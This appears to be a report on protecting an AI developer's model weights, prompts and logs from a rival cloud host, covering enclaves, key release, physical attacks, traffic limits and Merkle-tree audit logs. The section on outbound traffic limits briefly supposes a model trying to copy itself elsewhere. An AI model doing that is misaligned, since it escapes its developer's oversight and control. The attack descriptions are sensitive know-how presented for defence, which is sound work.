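In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009), Ristenpart, Tromer, Shacham and Savage showed that an attacker on Amazon's cloud could spend a few dollars and have about a 40% chance of getting a virtual machine onto the same physical server as a chosen victim. The attacker could then measure how busy the victim was. They suggested letting customers pay for servers that nobody else could use, which AWS now offers.

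In January 2024, the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some accelerators from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination that left a small, fast memory uncleared between one program and the next. Trail of Bits used the flaw to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user on the same chip. Manufacturers issued fixes for some devices, and Nvidia's chips were not vulnerable. Other tenants can't use the flaw against a developer that doesn't share its accelerators, but the developer's own customers could still spy on one another if it let them run programs on the same vulnerable chip.

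In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, widely used software that gives containers access to accelerators. A container packages a program with the files it needs but shares the core of the operating system with other containers on the server. The flaw allowed a malicious container to take control of the whole server and reach every other tenant's data on it. Nvidia released a fix, and Wiz advised companies not to rely on containers as their only barrier.

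Dedicated servers would limit the damage from such a flaw but not eliminate it. If a developer's customers can ask a model to write and run code, and the developer runs each customer's code in a container, an escape would expose the developer's other customers but not the cloud host's other tenants. On rented bare metal, the developer would also normally have to install the corrected version itself.

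Dedicated hardware does not prevent leaks inside the developer's own service. When a language model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results in a cache to avoid calculating them again. If two customers' prompts begin the same way, the service can use the same stored results for both. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) identifies this sharing as a way prompts can leak between customers. A faster reply can reveal that someone else has already sent similar text. The developer can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each customer, though this requires more computing.

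Flaws in equipment that the host controls are more serious for a large developer, because the developer still depends on that equipment when it rents whole servers. A fault in the control plane, the network switches or the management controllers could expose a tenant with 100,000 accelerators as easily as one with a single virtual machine.

### What the host can still observe

Even if every barrier works, the host still powers, connects and repairs the machines, and it learns something about the developer's work from each of these tasks.

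| What the host observes | What a rival could infer |
| --- | --- |
| Power draw | Thousands of chips near full power for weeks suggest training; a load that follows the working day suggests serving customers |
| Traffic leaving the site | How heavily customers use the model, and whether a launch has attracted more of them |
| A very large transfer into the site | That a new model may have arrived, and roughly how big it is |
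| When jobs start and stop | How long a training run lasted, and whether the developer abandoned or restarted it |
| Hardware faults and repair requests | How hard the developer drives its machines and how much time it loses to breakdowns |

Some of these observations yield surprisingly exact estimates. Suppose a host sees a tenant run 100,000 accelerators steadily for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. The host knows the make of chip and therefore its top speed, say 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. It doesn't know how much of that speed the tenant achieves, so it guesses 40%. The training run then took about

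100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

If the true share was anywhere between 30% and 50%, the answer would still lie between roughly 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 3.9 × 10<sup>26</sup>. A rival could compare that with its own training runs to judge how ambitious the new model is. (An examiner could use the same figures to check what the developer says about its training.)

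The size of a model is harder to estimate. If a tenant copies a two-terabyte file onto its servers, the file could hold a model with about a trillion weights at two bytes each. But developers often store weights in one byte or less, and the file might be something else, such as training data. A host would learn more if it saw the tenant copy files of the same size to thousands of servers just before a public launch.

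This information loses value quickly. Once the developer has released a model, anyone can use it and measure its speed and abilities. Before then, a rival that knew a large training run had just ended could bring forward its own launch or cut its prices. A developer can obscure this information by running unnecessary computations, as in Lampson's masking, but that uses capacity it could have used for training.

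### Control over supply

A host can switch off a tenant's machines in seconds, whether or not the data on them is encrypted. It can also cut the tenant's capacity less openly, by delivering new machines late or leaving the tenant's repairs until last. Nitro doesn't prevent the host from doing either. Redford and Kuan describe a design that limits how many servers one employee's commands can affect, so that an insider's misuse would do about as much harm as an ordinary hardware failure. Those limits protect customers from a rogue employee but don't prevent AWS itself from withdrawing a service.

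A tenant's protection against losing its compute therefore comes from its contract and from having other suppliers. Anthropic and SpaceX could each end their agreements on 90 days' notice, according to the passage of SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus that Willison reproduces. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports the same notice period. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, described a slightly firmer commitment that month. Gizmodo quotes him calling it a "180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter" and saying that SpaceX had asked for the short term.

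Anthropic's October prospectus still included the 90-day right but said that neither company could use it yet. According to Infobae, neither side can cancel the agreements during their initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, either can leave on 90 days' written notice, so the agreements could end in late April and late June 2027 at the earliest. Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November left these terms unchanged.

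A 180-day period that began in May would have ended in November 2026. The later dates suggest that the companies extended it, or started new periods for capacity they added when they amended the agreements. Either way, Anthropic has more certainty than in May, but only for a few months. For the most part, its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft can be cancelled only if a party commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, according to Infobae, which cites Data Center Dynamics.

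Ninety days is plenty of time to copy a model's weights to another site, but finding somewhere to run them is harder. SpaceX's original price covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips, according to the German stock-market article *SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally*, and few suppliers could replace that many within three months. Anthropic might have to limit how much customers could use Claude, or delay training.

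SpaceX would also lose revenue if the agreements ended. Kutgun Maral, an analyst at Evercore ISI, calculates that the full fees would provide 25% to 28% of the revenue SpaceX forecasts for the first quarter of 2027, according to the same article. In November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts suggested that the arrangement would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, Infobae reports. Neither company is known to have given notice.

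### Musk's statement about harm to humanity

News reports in May also described a second, much broader right to withdraw capacity. It goes back to Musk's posts on X when the deal became public, which Willison reproduces. Musk compared renting out computers to launching competitors' satellites, and said SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that were taking the right steps to make sure their AI was good for humanity. He added, "We reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if a company's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

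This wording applies the condition to AI companies in general, without naming Anthropic or Claude, mentioning a contract or defining harm. Fortune (2026) reported it as a right over Anthropic's AI and called it a "kill-switch clause", but noted that it was absent from the press release. Euronews (2026) wrote that nobody had confirmed whether the contract contained it. NDTV described an alleged contract clause, the "Humanity Clause", that applied to Claude.

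The post is good evidence that Musk wanted such a power, but not that SpaceX has a contractual right to it. SpaceX may not need that right, because once the initial periods end, it can give 90 days' notice for any reason, including a belief that Claude is harmful. A separate clause would matter only if it let SpaceX act sooner.

### Should a host be able to cut off a tenant?

Hosts have ordinary reasons to want this power. They may have to cut the load to prevent a fire or a power failure, and they may want to stop serving a tenant that has stopped paying. A host may also want its machines back. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* interprets the short term as a way for SpaceX to recover capacity if Grok's training needs grow. SpaceX paid for the chips, and a company that expects to need them later has good reason not to rent them out for a decade.

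Safety is also a reason for a host to keep some means of switching off its tenants. If a model running on the host's machines were helping to carry out an attack, and its developer could not or would not stop it, the host might be the only other party able to do so quickly.

A host is often badly placed to judge whether a model is causing harm, because the better a developer protects its data from the host, the less the host can see of what the model is doing. At a site with strong protections, SpaceX would know how much power Claude used but would have to learn about any harm from the news, the authorities or Anthropic. Willison presumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harming humanity, and calls this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic. Euronews reports that Grok, the model made by Musk's own company, produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days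 in early 2026, which led to investigations on three continents.

A rival host also gains from a shutdown, whether or not the model was harmful, because the shutdown weakens a competitor and frees thousands of chips. Musk's word "reclaim" covers both stopping the tenant and getting the machines back. A contract could separate these by letting the host stop a tenant immediately in an emergency, but requiring it to leave the machines idle until an outside party had decided whether the stop was justified. The host would lose rent in the meantime and could not use the chips for its own models, so it would have less to gain from a false alarm.

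## Separating model weights from the host

A developer that loses its machines can rent others, but it cannot take back stolen weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model indefinitely on any suitable hardware and retrain it to remove the developer's safeguards.

Weights are also the hardest thing on a shared site to isolate from the host. A developer can encrypt a log as soon as its software writes it and keep it encrypted until someone needs to read it. But the weights of a model in service have to stay readable in memory at every site that serves customers, on machines the host's staff can physically access.

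*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out a design for keeping model weights secret from the host. It covers inference (running a finished model to answer requests) but not training. The paper considers homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, but judges it too immature for large models. The design relies instead on trusted execution environments, also called enclaves.

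Unlike an ordinary program, an enclave runs in memory that the hardware keeps other software, including the operating system and the hypervisor, from reading. The hardware also turns off the debugging tools that would let someone watch the enclave run, and it can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running. The design assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the rest of the server, the network and the disks, so a developer can treat its host as the attacker.

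### The path of one weight file

Suppose a developer wants to run a model with a one-terabyte weights file on a host's servers. The process uses four kinds of key.

| Key | Who holds it | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data key | Nobody outside the enclave in readable form, once the developer has encrypted the file | Decrypts the weights |
| Master key | The key service, which the developer or the host may run | Decrypts the data key |
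| Attestation key | The hardware; the chip's maker usually vouches for it, but on AWS's enclaves the host does | Signs the statement of which code is running |
| Temporary key pair | The enclave, which makes a new pair and never releases the private half | Lets the key service send the data key to that enclave alone |

Before the developer sends the file, it and the host agree on the program that will run in the enclave, a loader that fetches the weights, decrypts them and runs the model. The loader contains no secrets, so both companies can read its source code. They also need to know that the compiled program matches that code, because a host that compiled it alone could add a function that sent the weights out. One solution is for each company to compile the source separately and compare the results. They then record the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the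 program changes.

The developer encrypts the weights with the data key, and the key service encrypts the data key with the master key. The developer then uploads the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key to the host's storage. A thief who copied the encrypted weights could keep them for years, hoping to steal the key later or break the encryption.

When the developer needs the model, the host's software starts the enclave. The hardware takes fingerprints of the loader and of the software that started it, and puts them into an attestation document. The enclave adds the public half of its temporary key pair, and the hardware signs the whole document with the attestation key.

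The enclave sends this document to the key service along with the encrypted data key. The service checks the signature, which proves that genuine hardware produced the document, provided that nobody has stolen the attestation key. It also compares the fingerprints with an approved list, which proves that the enclave is running the agreed program. Neither check proves that the program is free of bugs or that nobody has opened the server's case.

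If both checks succeed, the service decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the enclave's temporary public key. The host's network carries the reply, but only the enclave can decrypt it.

The enclave then has to load the weights into the accelerators. The safest accelerators have their own enclaves and can get the data key directly, so the main processor only passes along encrypted data. Others rely on an enclave in the main processor, which decrypts the weights and encrypts them again before sending them to the accelerator. If the accelerator has no enclave, the hardware can at least stop other programs from using it, but the weights reach it unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this last setup "is not airtight".

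When the enclave shuts down, the readable weights and the temporary private key should disappear from memory. The encrypted file stays on disk for the next launch. If the developer has retired the loader because of a flaw, it must also remove that version from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker could start the old loader, which would still pass both checks and receive the data key, and then use the flaw to extract the weights.

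### Who should run the key service

Whoever controls the master key can decrypt the weights without attacking an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep the key.

The most convenient place to keep the decryption key is the host's own key service, which can already check the host's enclaves. But the host runs that service, so it could bypass the rules on who may use the key and decrypt the weights itself, which defeats the purpose of the enclave for a developer that distrusts its host. An outsider who took over the developer's administrator account could also decrypt the weights by finding the encrypted file, changing those rules, and asking the service to decrypt it.

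The developer can instead run the key service on its own machines, perhaps at another company's site. The host can't edit the rules there, but the developer then has to build a secure service, check attestation documents correctly and protect a connection that crosses the internet. A mistake in checking signatures could let a fake enclave obtain the key.

The remaining choice is to run the key service inside an enclave, so that the master key is never readable anywhere else. This is difficult because some enclaves have no permanent storage and lose all their data when they stop.

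The developer of an especially dangerous model can keep the key-release service offline, wherever it runs, and connect it only when an enclave needs to start. Refusing to release keys prevents new enclaves from starting, but it doesn't affect weights that a running enclave has already loaded.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in enclaves, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this kind of key release. It lets a developer specify the conditions under which a machine outside its control may decrypt its weights. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, OPAQUE aims the standard at developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure. A developer whose cloud host is a rival has much the same problem.

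The manifest adds a defence against an attacker reusing an attestation from an earlier launch. Before sending its attestation, the enclave asks the key service, which OPAQUE calls a broker, for a single-use random challenge, which the attestation must include. The broker also checks whether the hardware's certificates have been revoked. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

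OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 accelerator and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the model's side of the exchange in one ordinary program, with invented attestation evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the accompanying test suite pass, but they use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the accelerator, so they show only that the software applies its rules correctly. A developer would have to run a separate test to learn whether secrets stay protected on its host's machines.

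Help Net Security points out that even a test on real hardware has a limit. An attacker who has extracted an attestation key from a chip can produce valid signatures that the broker cannot distinguish from the chip's own.

### What current accelerators support

Nvidia's H100 was the company's first accelerator with an enclave mode. Software in the main processor's enclave checks the H100's attestation, and the two chips then encrypt what passes between them. In this mode, the H100 blocks outside access to its memory but does not encrypt that memory or the fast links to other accelerators. Those links matter because a large model is spread over several accelerators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not cover the security of these links in their paper and treat the accelerator as a single device. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, added encryption on the links.

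The loss of speed is modest when the model fits on one accelerator. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik, Mettaz and Hoefler, 2025) measured a drop of 4% to 8% in the number of words an H100 could process per second. The loss shrank as the chip handled more requests at once or longer texts, because most of it comes from encrypting data entering and leaving the accelerator, which takes up a smaller share of long calculations. If the same loss applied to all the capacity that Anthropic first rented from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, it would be worth $50 million to $100 million a month. A model spread over many chips could lose more or less, depending on how the links between them perform.

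Google and Amazon design their own accelerators. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a service that runs its Gemini models on its TPU chips in a protected environment so that Google's staff cannot read users' data. Google owns both the model and the machines, so the service's success would not show that a TPU can hide a tenant's weights from Google. Amazon said in 2024 that it planned to let customers encrypt data with keys they controlled, send it to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and have it decrypted only on the chip.

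An enclave helps protect model weights from a host because somebody else, normally the chip's maker, vouches for the hardware. When Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium or Google's TPUs, the chip's maker is also the host, and it builds competing models. Even with a signed statement produced by Amazon's hardware that Amazon cannot read the weights, Anthropic is relying on Amazon's word unless outsiders have inspected the hardware and its signing keys. The enclave would still stop a dishonest technician from reading the weights. To read them on Nvidia's chips, Amazon or Google would need Nvidia's help or a way to break into the hardware.

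### Physical attacks

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers showed that breaking in can be cheap for someone who has the server in front of them.

| Attack | Researchers | Cost of equipment | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham | About $50 | Broke into Intel's enclaves and defeated AMD's attestation on servers with an older type of memory |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | About $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key from an Intel server with the older memory |
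| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys from a newer Intel server and secrets from AMD's enclaves; also undermined attestation for Nvidia's accelerators |

Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. AMD said it did not plan a fix for TEE.fail. Intel advised keeping servers in a physically secure place.

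That advice makes sense for most customers, who worry about hackers on the internet and trust the data centre's guards, but it doesn't help a developer whose concern is the host, which employs those guards. The extraction of an attestation key is especially serious because whoever holds the key does not have to attack the server that runs the model. A host that had taken a key from one machine could forge an attestation for another, unprotected machine, and the developer's key service would send that machine the data key.

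A developer can make tampering harder by approving only particular chips, by serial number, instead of every genuine chip of a given make. It can also have its own staff install the servers, seal the cases and watch them on its own cameras. These measures make tampering more likely to leave evidence, but a host would have to agree to them, and they cost more at a site with thousands of servers than at one with a few dozen.

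Security specialists regard better hardware as a priority. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop and interviews with more than 20 experts and officials. Participants ranked confidential computing, which uses enclaves to protect weights and other sensitive material, fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security. They ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security services to AI companies and helped design the interviews. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers checked it for bias.

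### Limits on outbound traffic

Another approach is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Because a large model's weights take up so much data, stealing them would then take long enough for someone to notice. Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025.

Take the one-terabyte file again, and a limit of one megabyte a second:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days.

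A security team that reviewed the traffic once a day would find the theft before the thief had copied 9% of the file, and an incomplete set of weights will not run. A thief who first halved the space each weight takes up would need 5.8 days to copy the whole file.

The limit has to apply to the site's total traffic. If 50 servers could each send a megabyte a second, a thief who used all of them would finish in about five and a half hours. But the site also has to send answers to customers. Suppose it serves 100,000 people at once and each receives 50 tokens a second (a token is a short piece of text, here about four bytes). That is 20 megabytes a second, and at that rate a thief could send out the whole file in 14 hours. A busy developer therefore can't cap all traffic at one megabyte a second, but it can let the machines that hold the weights send answers only through a gateway that checks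 them, and apply the strict limit to all other traffic. A patient thief might then hide pieces of the weights in what look like ordinary answers, which would be a covert channel in Lampson's sense.

These limits work against people who have to use the monitored network, such as a hacker in another country or a dishonest employee at the developer's office. They would also slow down a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere. They don't stop the host, which usually runs the switches and could exempt a transfer inside the building from the limit. A common 100-gigabit link could carry the file to another server there in 80 seconds. A technician could also carry the file out on a disk, but would first have to get a readable copy out of memory if the weights on the server's disk are encrypted. Because traffic limits and enclaves protect against different people, a developer with a rival host needs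 both.

### Which attackers a developer promises to stop

No developer can stop every attacker, so a developer that promises security has to specify which attackers it can stop. RAND, an American research institute, proposed five levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. A developer at security level 1 (SL1) can stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can stop professionals who attack whatever looks easy. SL3 covers criminal gangs and dishonest insiders. SL4 covers ordinary operations by the most capable states' hackers, and SL5 covers those states' top-priority operations.

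RAND strongly recommended enclaves for SL4 and SL5, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. At those levels, the enclave must withstand physical attacks, its code must be audited, and the encryption key must never leave it. The 2025 attacks suggest that the processors the researchers tested did not meet the first requirement.

Anthropic's voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks uses its own scale, the AI Safety Levels. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company adopted the level 3 (ASL-3) protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The version of the policy then in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), became the subject of a public dispute that November over whether it covered cloud hosts.

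Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, started the dispute with a post there, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025). He quoted Anthropic's promise to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy's list of these attackers included corporate espionage teams. Since customers could use Claude in many of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud regions, Habryka inferred that the weights were in many of those companies' data centres.

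He then imagined a senior executive at one of the three ordering a team to steal the weights. The team could alter the records of who entered the building, or redirect the setup of a new server to a different machine. He argued that a competent team with nearly unlimited physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty. He cited Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference for what it would take to prevent this, and noted that most data centres did not yet do most of it. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy, though he didn't consider the choice especially reckless.

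Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud and had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, answered that the scenario was outside the policy. An amendment of 14 May 2025 had excluded "sophisticated insiders", which the policy defined as insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process weights. Karnofsky thought it natural to count a partner's staff as insiders if they had authorised access. He also doubted that the hosts had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft. His main concern at Claude's level of ability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

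Habryka objected that almost nobody would read "insiders" to include another company's staff. He estimated that including them would raise the number of people excluded from the promise from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky replied that he had meant only people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he expected most of them to work at Anthropic. Habryka answered that the promise would then cover most of the hosts' executives again, because they could reach the machines but had no permission to take the weights.

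Karnofsky later seemed to accept part of this point. His impression was that the policy did cover partners' employees who had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights, and that Anthropic was highly protected against these employees. He added that the judgement wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners.

Anthropic's published reason for the May amendment fits Habryka's reading better. It refers to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft", which most readers would take to mean Anthropic's employees. But after Karnofsky narrowed his definition, the wording mattered less than whether the protections would work against a determined host, which outsiders can't check. Clinton's assurance carries some weight because he was responsible for security and knew the arrangements.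 Habryka knew how data centres generally work but had no inside knowledge of Anthropic's.

They also disagreed about whether a host would ever try. Habryka put the chance that at least one of the three would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6%. To explain how it could become tempting, he imagined a company with 30% of its share price depending on whether it had the best model. If stealing a rival's weights made that 10 percentage points more likely, the expected gain would be

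0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of the company's value.

With a 10% chance of getting caught, the theft would pay only if exposure cost the company less than 30% of its value. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur who argued with Habryka on X, replied that such a theft would be a felony and could send executives to prison. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests for a smaller gain. Habryka's calculation treats the company as a single decision-maker, but the executive who ordered the theft would personally risk prison, so 6% looks high for the conditions of late 2025, though it might not be for a host under more competitive pressure.

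### The policy since 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July has no clause on cloud hosts. It neither commits Anthropic to protecting the weights from them nor excludes them.

Anthropic now commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, but its policy no longer lists the attackers those protections must stop. Anthropic (2026) still publishes the security measures it planned in October 2024 for ASL-3. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights must give a reason, get a colleague's approval and use a hardware security device, and the access is temporary. The plans also include fake weights to catch intruders. These measures mostly restrict people who reach the weights through Anthropic's systems, and a host's technician can physically access the server without Anthropic's approval.

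Anthropic recommends the stricter standards for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them on its own. For AI that could automate AI research, or replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, it recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. Developers who followed that recommendation for models on rented machines would need enclaves that could resist physical tampering by the host.

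Anthropic writes that if a credible safety regime covered the whole industry, the companies under it "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". The policy is meant to prevent catastrophes, and a stolen model would be less dangerous in the hands of a company that had to follow the same safety rules. Anthropic would still have commercial reasons to keep Claude's weights from rival hosts such as SpaceX or Google, but the policy isn't meant to protect commercial interests.

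The policy does require Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it, which gives the officer a chance to object. An agreement to put Claude's weights on a competitor's machines would presumably need this review. With no written standard for hosts, the officer would have to decide whether the host's protections were good enough.

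## Separating audit trails

If a host's technician copied a developer's weights, the evidence would probably be in a log, and the host would have written most of the relevant logs. The developer can keep its own logs, but other people then have to decide whether to believe the developer.

### The records that one run leaves

Suppose a developer loads a model onto a hundred rented servers, uses it to answer customers' questions for a day and shuts it down. The table shows the records this usually leaves, although a contract can change who holds them.

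| Record | Who writes it | Who stores it | Who can read it | Who can delete it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doors and cameras | Host or landlord | Host or landlord | Host or landlord; the developer on request | Host or landlord |
| Power and cooling | Host's meters | Host; the electricity supplier has its own meter | Host | Host, except for the supplier's readings |
| Control plane (servers started, stopped and billed) | Host's software | Host, with a copy for the developer | Host; the developer for its own account | Each company, for its own copy |
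| Host staff's maintenance commands | Host's software | Host | Host; the developer if the host offers this | Host |
| Use of encryption keys | Whoever runs the key service | Whoever runs the key service | Whoever runs the key service; usually also the developer | Whoever runs the key service |
| Training and deployment | Developer's software | Developer, often on the host's disks | Developer | Developer; the host can destroy the disks |
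| Prompts and answers | Developer's serving program | Developer, often on the host's disks | Developer | Developer; the host can destroy the disks |

These records overlap, which helps an examiner find gaps. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, asks auditors to compare a developer's list of its models with its training logs, model repositories and deployment systems. A model missing from the list might still appear in one of those other sources. An auditor with access to the host's records could also find training runs that the developer never logged, because they would still have drawn power and the host would still have billed for the servers.

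### Owning a log and relying on it

The owner of a log decides who may read it and when to delete it. Other people can rely on the log only if they have good reason to think it is complete and unaltered. Anthropic, for example, owns the log of customers' conversations with Claude through its own service. A court that wanted to know what Claude did on a certain day would need some assurance that Anthropic hadn't removed entries that reflected badly on the company.

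If only the developer can read, change and delete a log, its customers' prompts are safe from the host, but an examiner has to trust the developer about what the log contains. Giving the host a readable copy would let the examiner check the developer's account, but it would also expose the prompts to a competitor.

Write-once storage gives audit logs partial protection. Several clouds let a tenant lock a file so that no one using the tenant's account, including its administrators, can delete it before a set date. This stops the developer from tampering with its own locked logs, but the host runs the storage, so an examiner who distrusts the host needs another safeguard. A developer can use cryptography to commit to the exact contents of a log without showing them to anyone.

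### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The developer and the host identify an enclave's program by its hash, and log entries can be identified the same way. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns data of any length into 32 bytes. Its hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and its hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so capitalizing one letter produces a very different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

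A hash chain uses this property to protect a whole log. If *X*<sub>i</sub> is entry number *i*, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to", the log's keeper calculates

*C*<sub>i</sub> = H(*C*<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ *X*<sub>i</sub>).

Each value *C* therefore depends on the new entry and every earlier one. If the keeper changes entry 2 of a four-entry log, *C*<sub>2</sub>, *C*<sub>3</sub> and *C*<sub>4</sub> all change. An outsider who wrote down the original *C*<sub>4</sub> will notice. Deleting or reordering entries has the same effect.

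Checking an old entry in a chain is slow because the outsider needs every later entry to reach the latest value. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, describe a design meant to make these checks faster. They calculate that proving a randomly chosen event belongs to a log of 80 million events would take about 40 million hashes, or 800 megabytes, with a chain. Their design needs about 3 kilobytes.

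The design is based on the Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. For a log with four entries, the keeper first hashes each entry to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then calculates

*e* = H(*a* ‖ *b*), *f* = H(*c* ‖ *d*), and root = H(*e* ‖ *f*).

The root is a fingerprint of the whole log. Suppose an examiner already has the root and wants proof that entry 3 belongs to the log. The keeper sends entry 3 with two hashes, *d* and *e*. The examiner hashes the entry to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *f*, and then combines *e* with *f*. If the result equals the root, entry 3 is genuine. To pass off a false entry, the keeper would have to find different data that produced the same hashes.

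The examiner never sees entries 1, 2 and 4. A developer could therefore give a court one conversation, prove that it came from the log, and keep every other customer's conversations secret. The developer should add a random number to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short entry and check the guess against its hash.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Four entries need two hashes, eight need three, and

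2<sup>30</sup> = 1,073,741,824,

so 30 hashes are enough for a log of a billion entries. At 32 bytes each, that is 960 bytes. A hash chain of the same length would need about half a billion hashes on average, or 16 gigabytes.

Writing the log also takes little computing power. Crosby and Wallach's prototype recorded 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, enough to log a billion events in less than a week. It recorded 10,500 a second when other hardware produced the digital signatures.

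### Outside witnesses

If only the log's keeper has the root, the tree doesn't protect anyone, because the keeper can alter an entry and calculate a new root. *Verifiable data structures*, transparency.dev's guide for people who build such logs, explains that outsiders have to keep their own copies of past roots.

An outsider with an old root can also check that a longer log still contains the shorter one. Suppose a witness received the root, *e*, when the log above had only two entries. After two more entries, the keeper sends the witness *f* and the new root. The witness combines *e* with *f*. If the result matches the new root, the keeper has added to the log without changing the first two entries.

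A dishonest keeper might instead maintain two versions of the log, one for the developer and one for the examiner. Each version would pass every test on its own. To catch this, the people who receive roots have to compare them, or the keeper has to publish each root where everyone can see it, such as in a newspaper. Crosby and Wallach assume that the keeper is completely untrustworthy but that at least one of the outsiders checking it is honest.

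These outsiders can divide the work. Crosby and Wallach imagine several organisations sharing one log, with each checking its own entries and occasionally comparing roots with the others. A host could keep its maintenance log this way, and each tenant could watch for commands that affected its own servers. The tenants would not need to trust one another with their data.

A tenant would also want proof that the host had given it every entry about its servers. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* says that an ordinary log cannot prove that a search has found everything, so a careful checker has to download the whole log. On a shared site, that would reveal other tenants' maintenance to their competitors. In Crosby and Wallach's solution, the log's keeper labels each entry, and the hash of each branch of the tree covers a summary of the labels below it. The host can then leave out any branch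 whose summary shows no entries for the tenant, and prove that the branch contains nothing relevant.

The same labels can help a developer follow privacy rules while keeping the log entries an examiner needs. A developer may have promised to delete customers' prompts after a certain time, while an examiner wants it to keep entries about serious incidents. If the developer labels the serious entries when it writes them, it can later delete a branch without that label, keep the branch's hash, and prove that it deleted nothing it had agreed to keep.

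Witnesses protect only entries that a root already covers. If the keeper sends a root every hour, it has up to an hour to change a new entry without anyone noticing. Sending roots more often shortens that period and adds little overhead.

### Events never logged and entries that were false from the start

The largest system of this kind protects websites. When a browser connects to a bank's site, it checks a certificate from a company, called a certificate authority, that vouches for the site's identity. A careless or hacked authority can issue a certificate for the bank's address to a criminal. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs of certificates that let anyone look for suspicious ones and audit the logs themselves.

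A log in this system gives whoever submits a certificate a signed timestamp as a receipt. According to Laurie, in an earlier draft of the standard, anyone who has seen the receipt can later ask the log's operator to prove that the certificate is in the log. If the operator can't, the receipt is evidence that the log is not working properly.

Receipts don't help with a certificate that nobody submits to a log. The designers' solution is to have browsers eventually reject any certificate that isn't in a log, so one that an authority issued secretly would be useless.

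Some data centre systems can block an act until they have logged it. A developer's key service can withhold a key until it has recorded the request, and a host's maintenance software can block a command until it has recorded who gave it. But a technician can attach a probe to a server's memory without going through any such program, so the only record may be camera footage or a door log entry.

As transparency.dev puts it, "Lies can also be recorded in logs," even when the logs are kept intact. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) says that a checker can produce irrefutable evidence that a log's operator has deleted an entry, but that a wrongly issued certificate does not conclusively prove misconduct by anyone. Only the owner of a web address can say for certain whether they requested a certificate, so someone with that knowledge has to read the entries soon enough to prevent harm.

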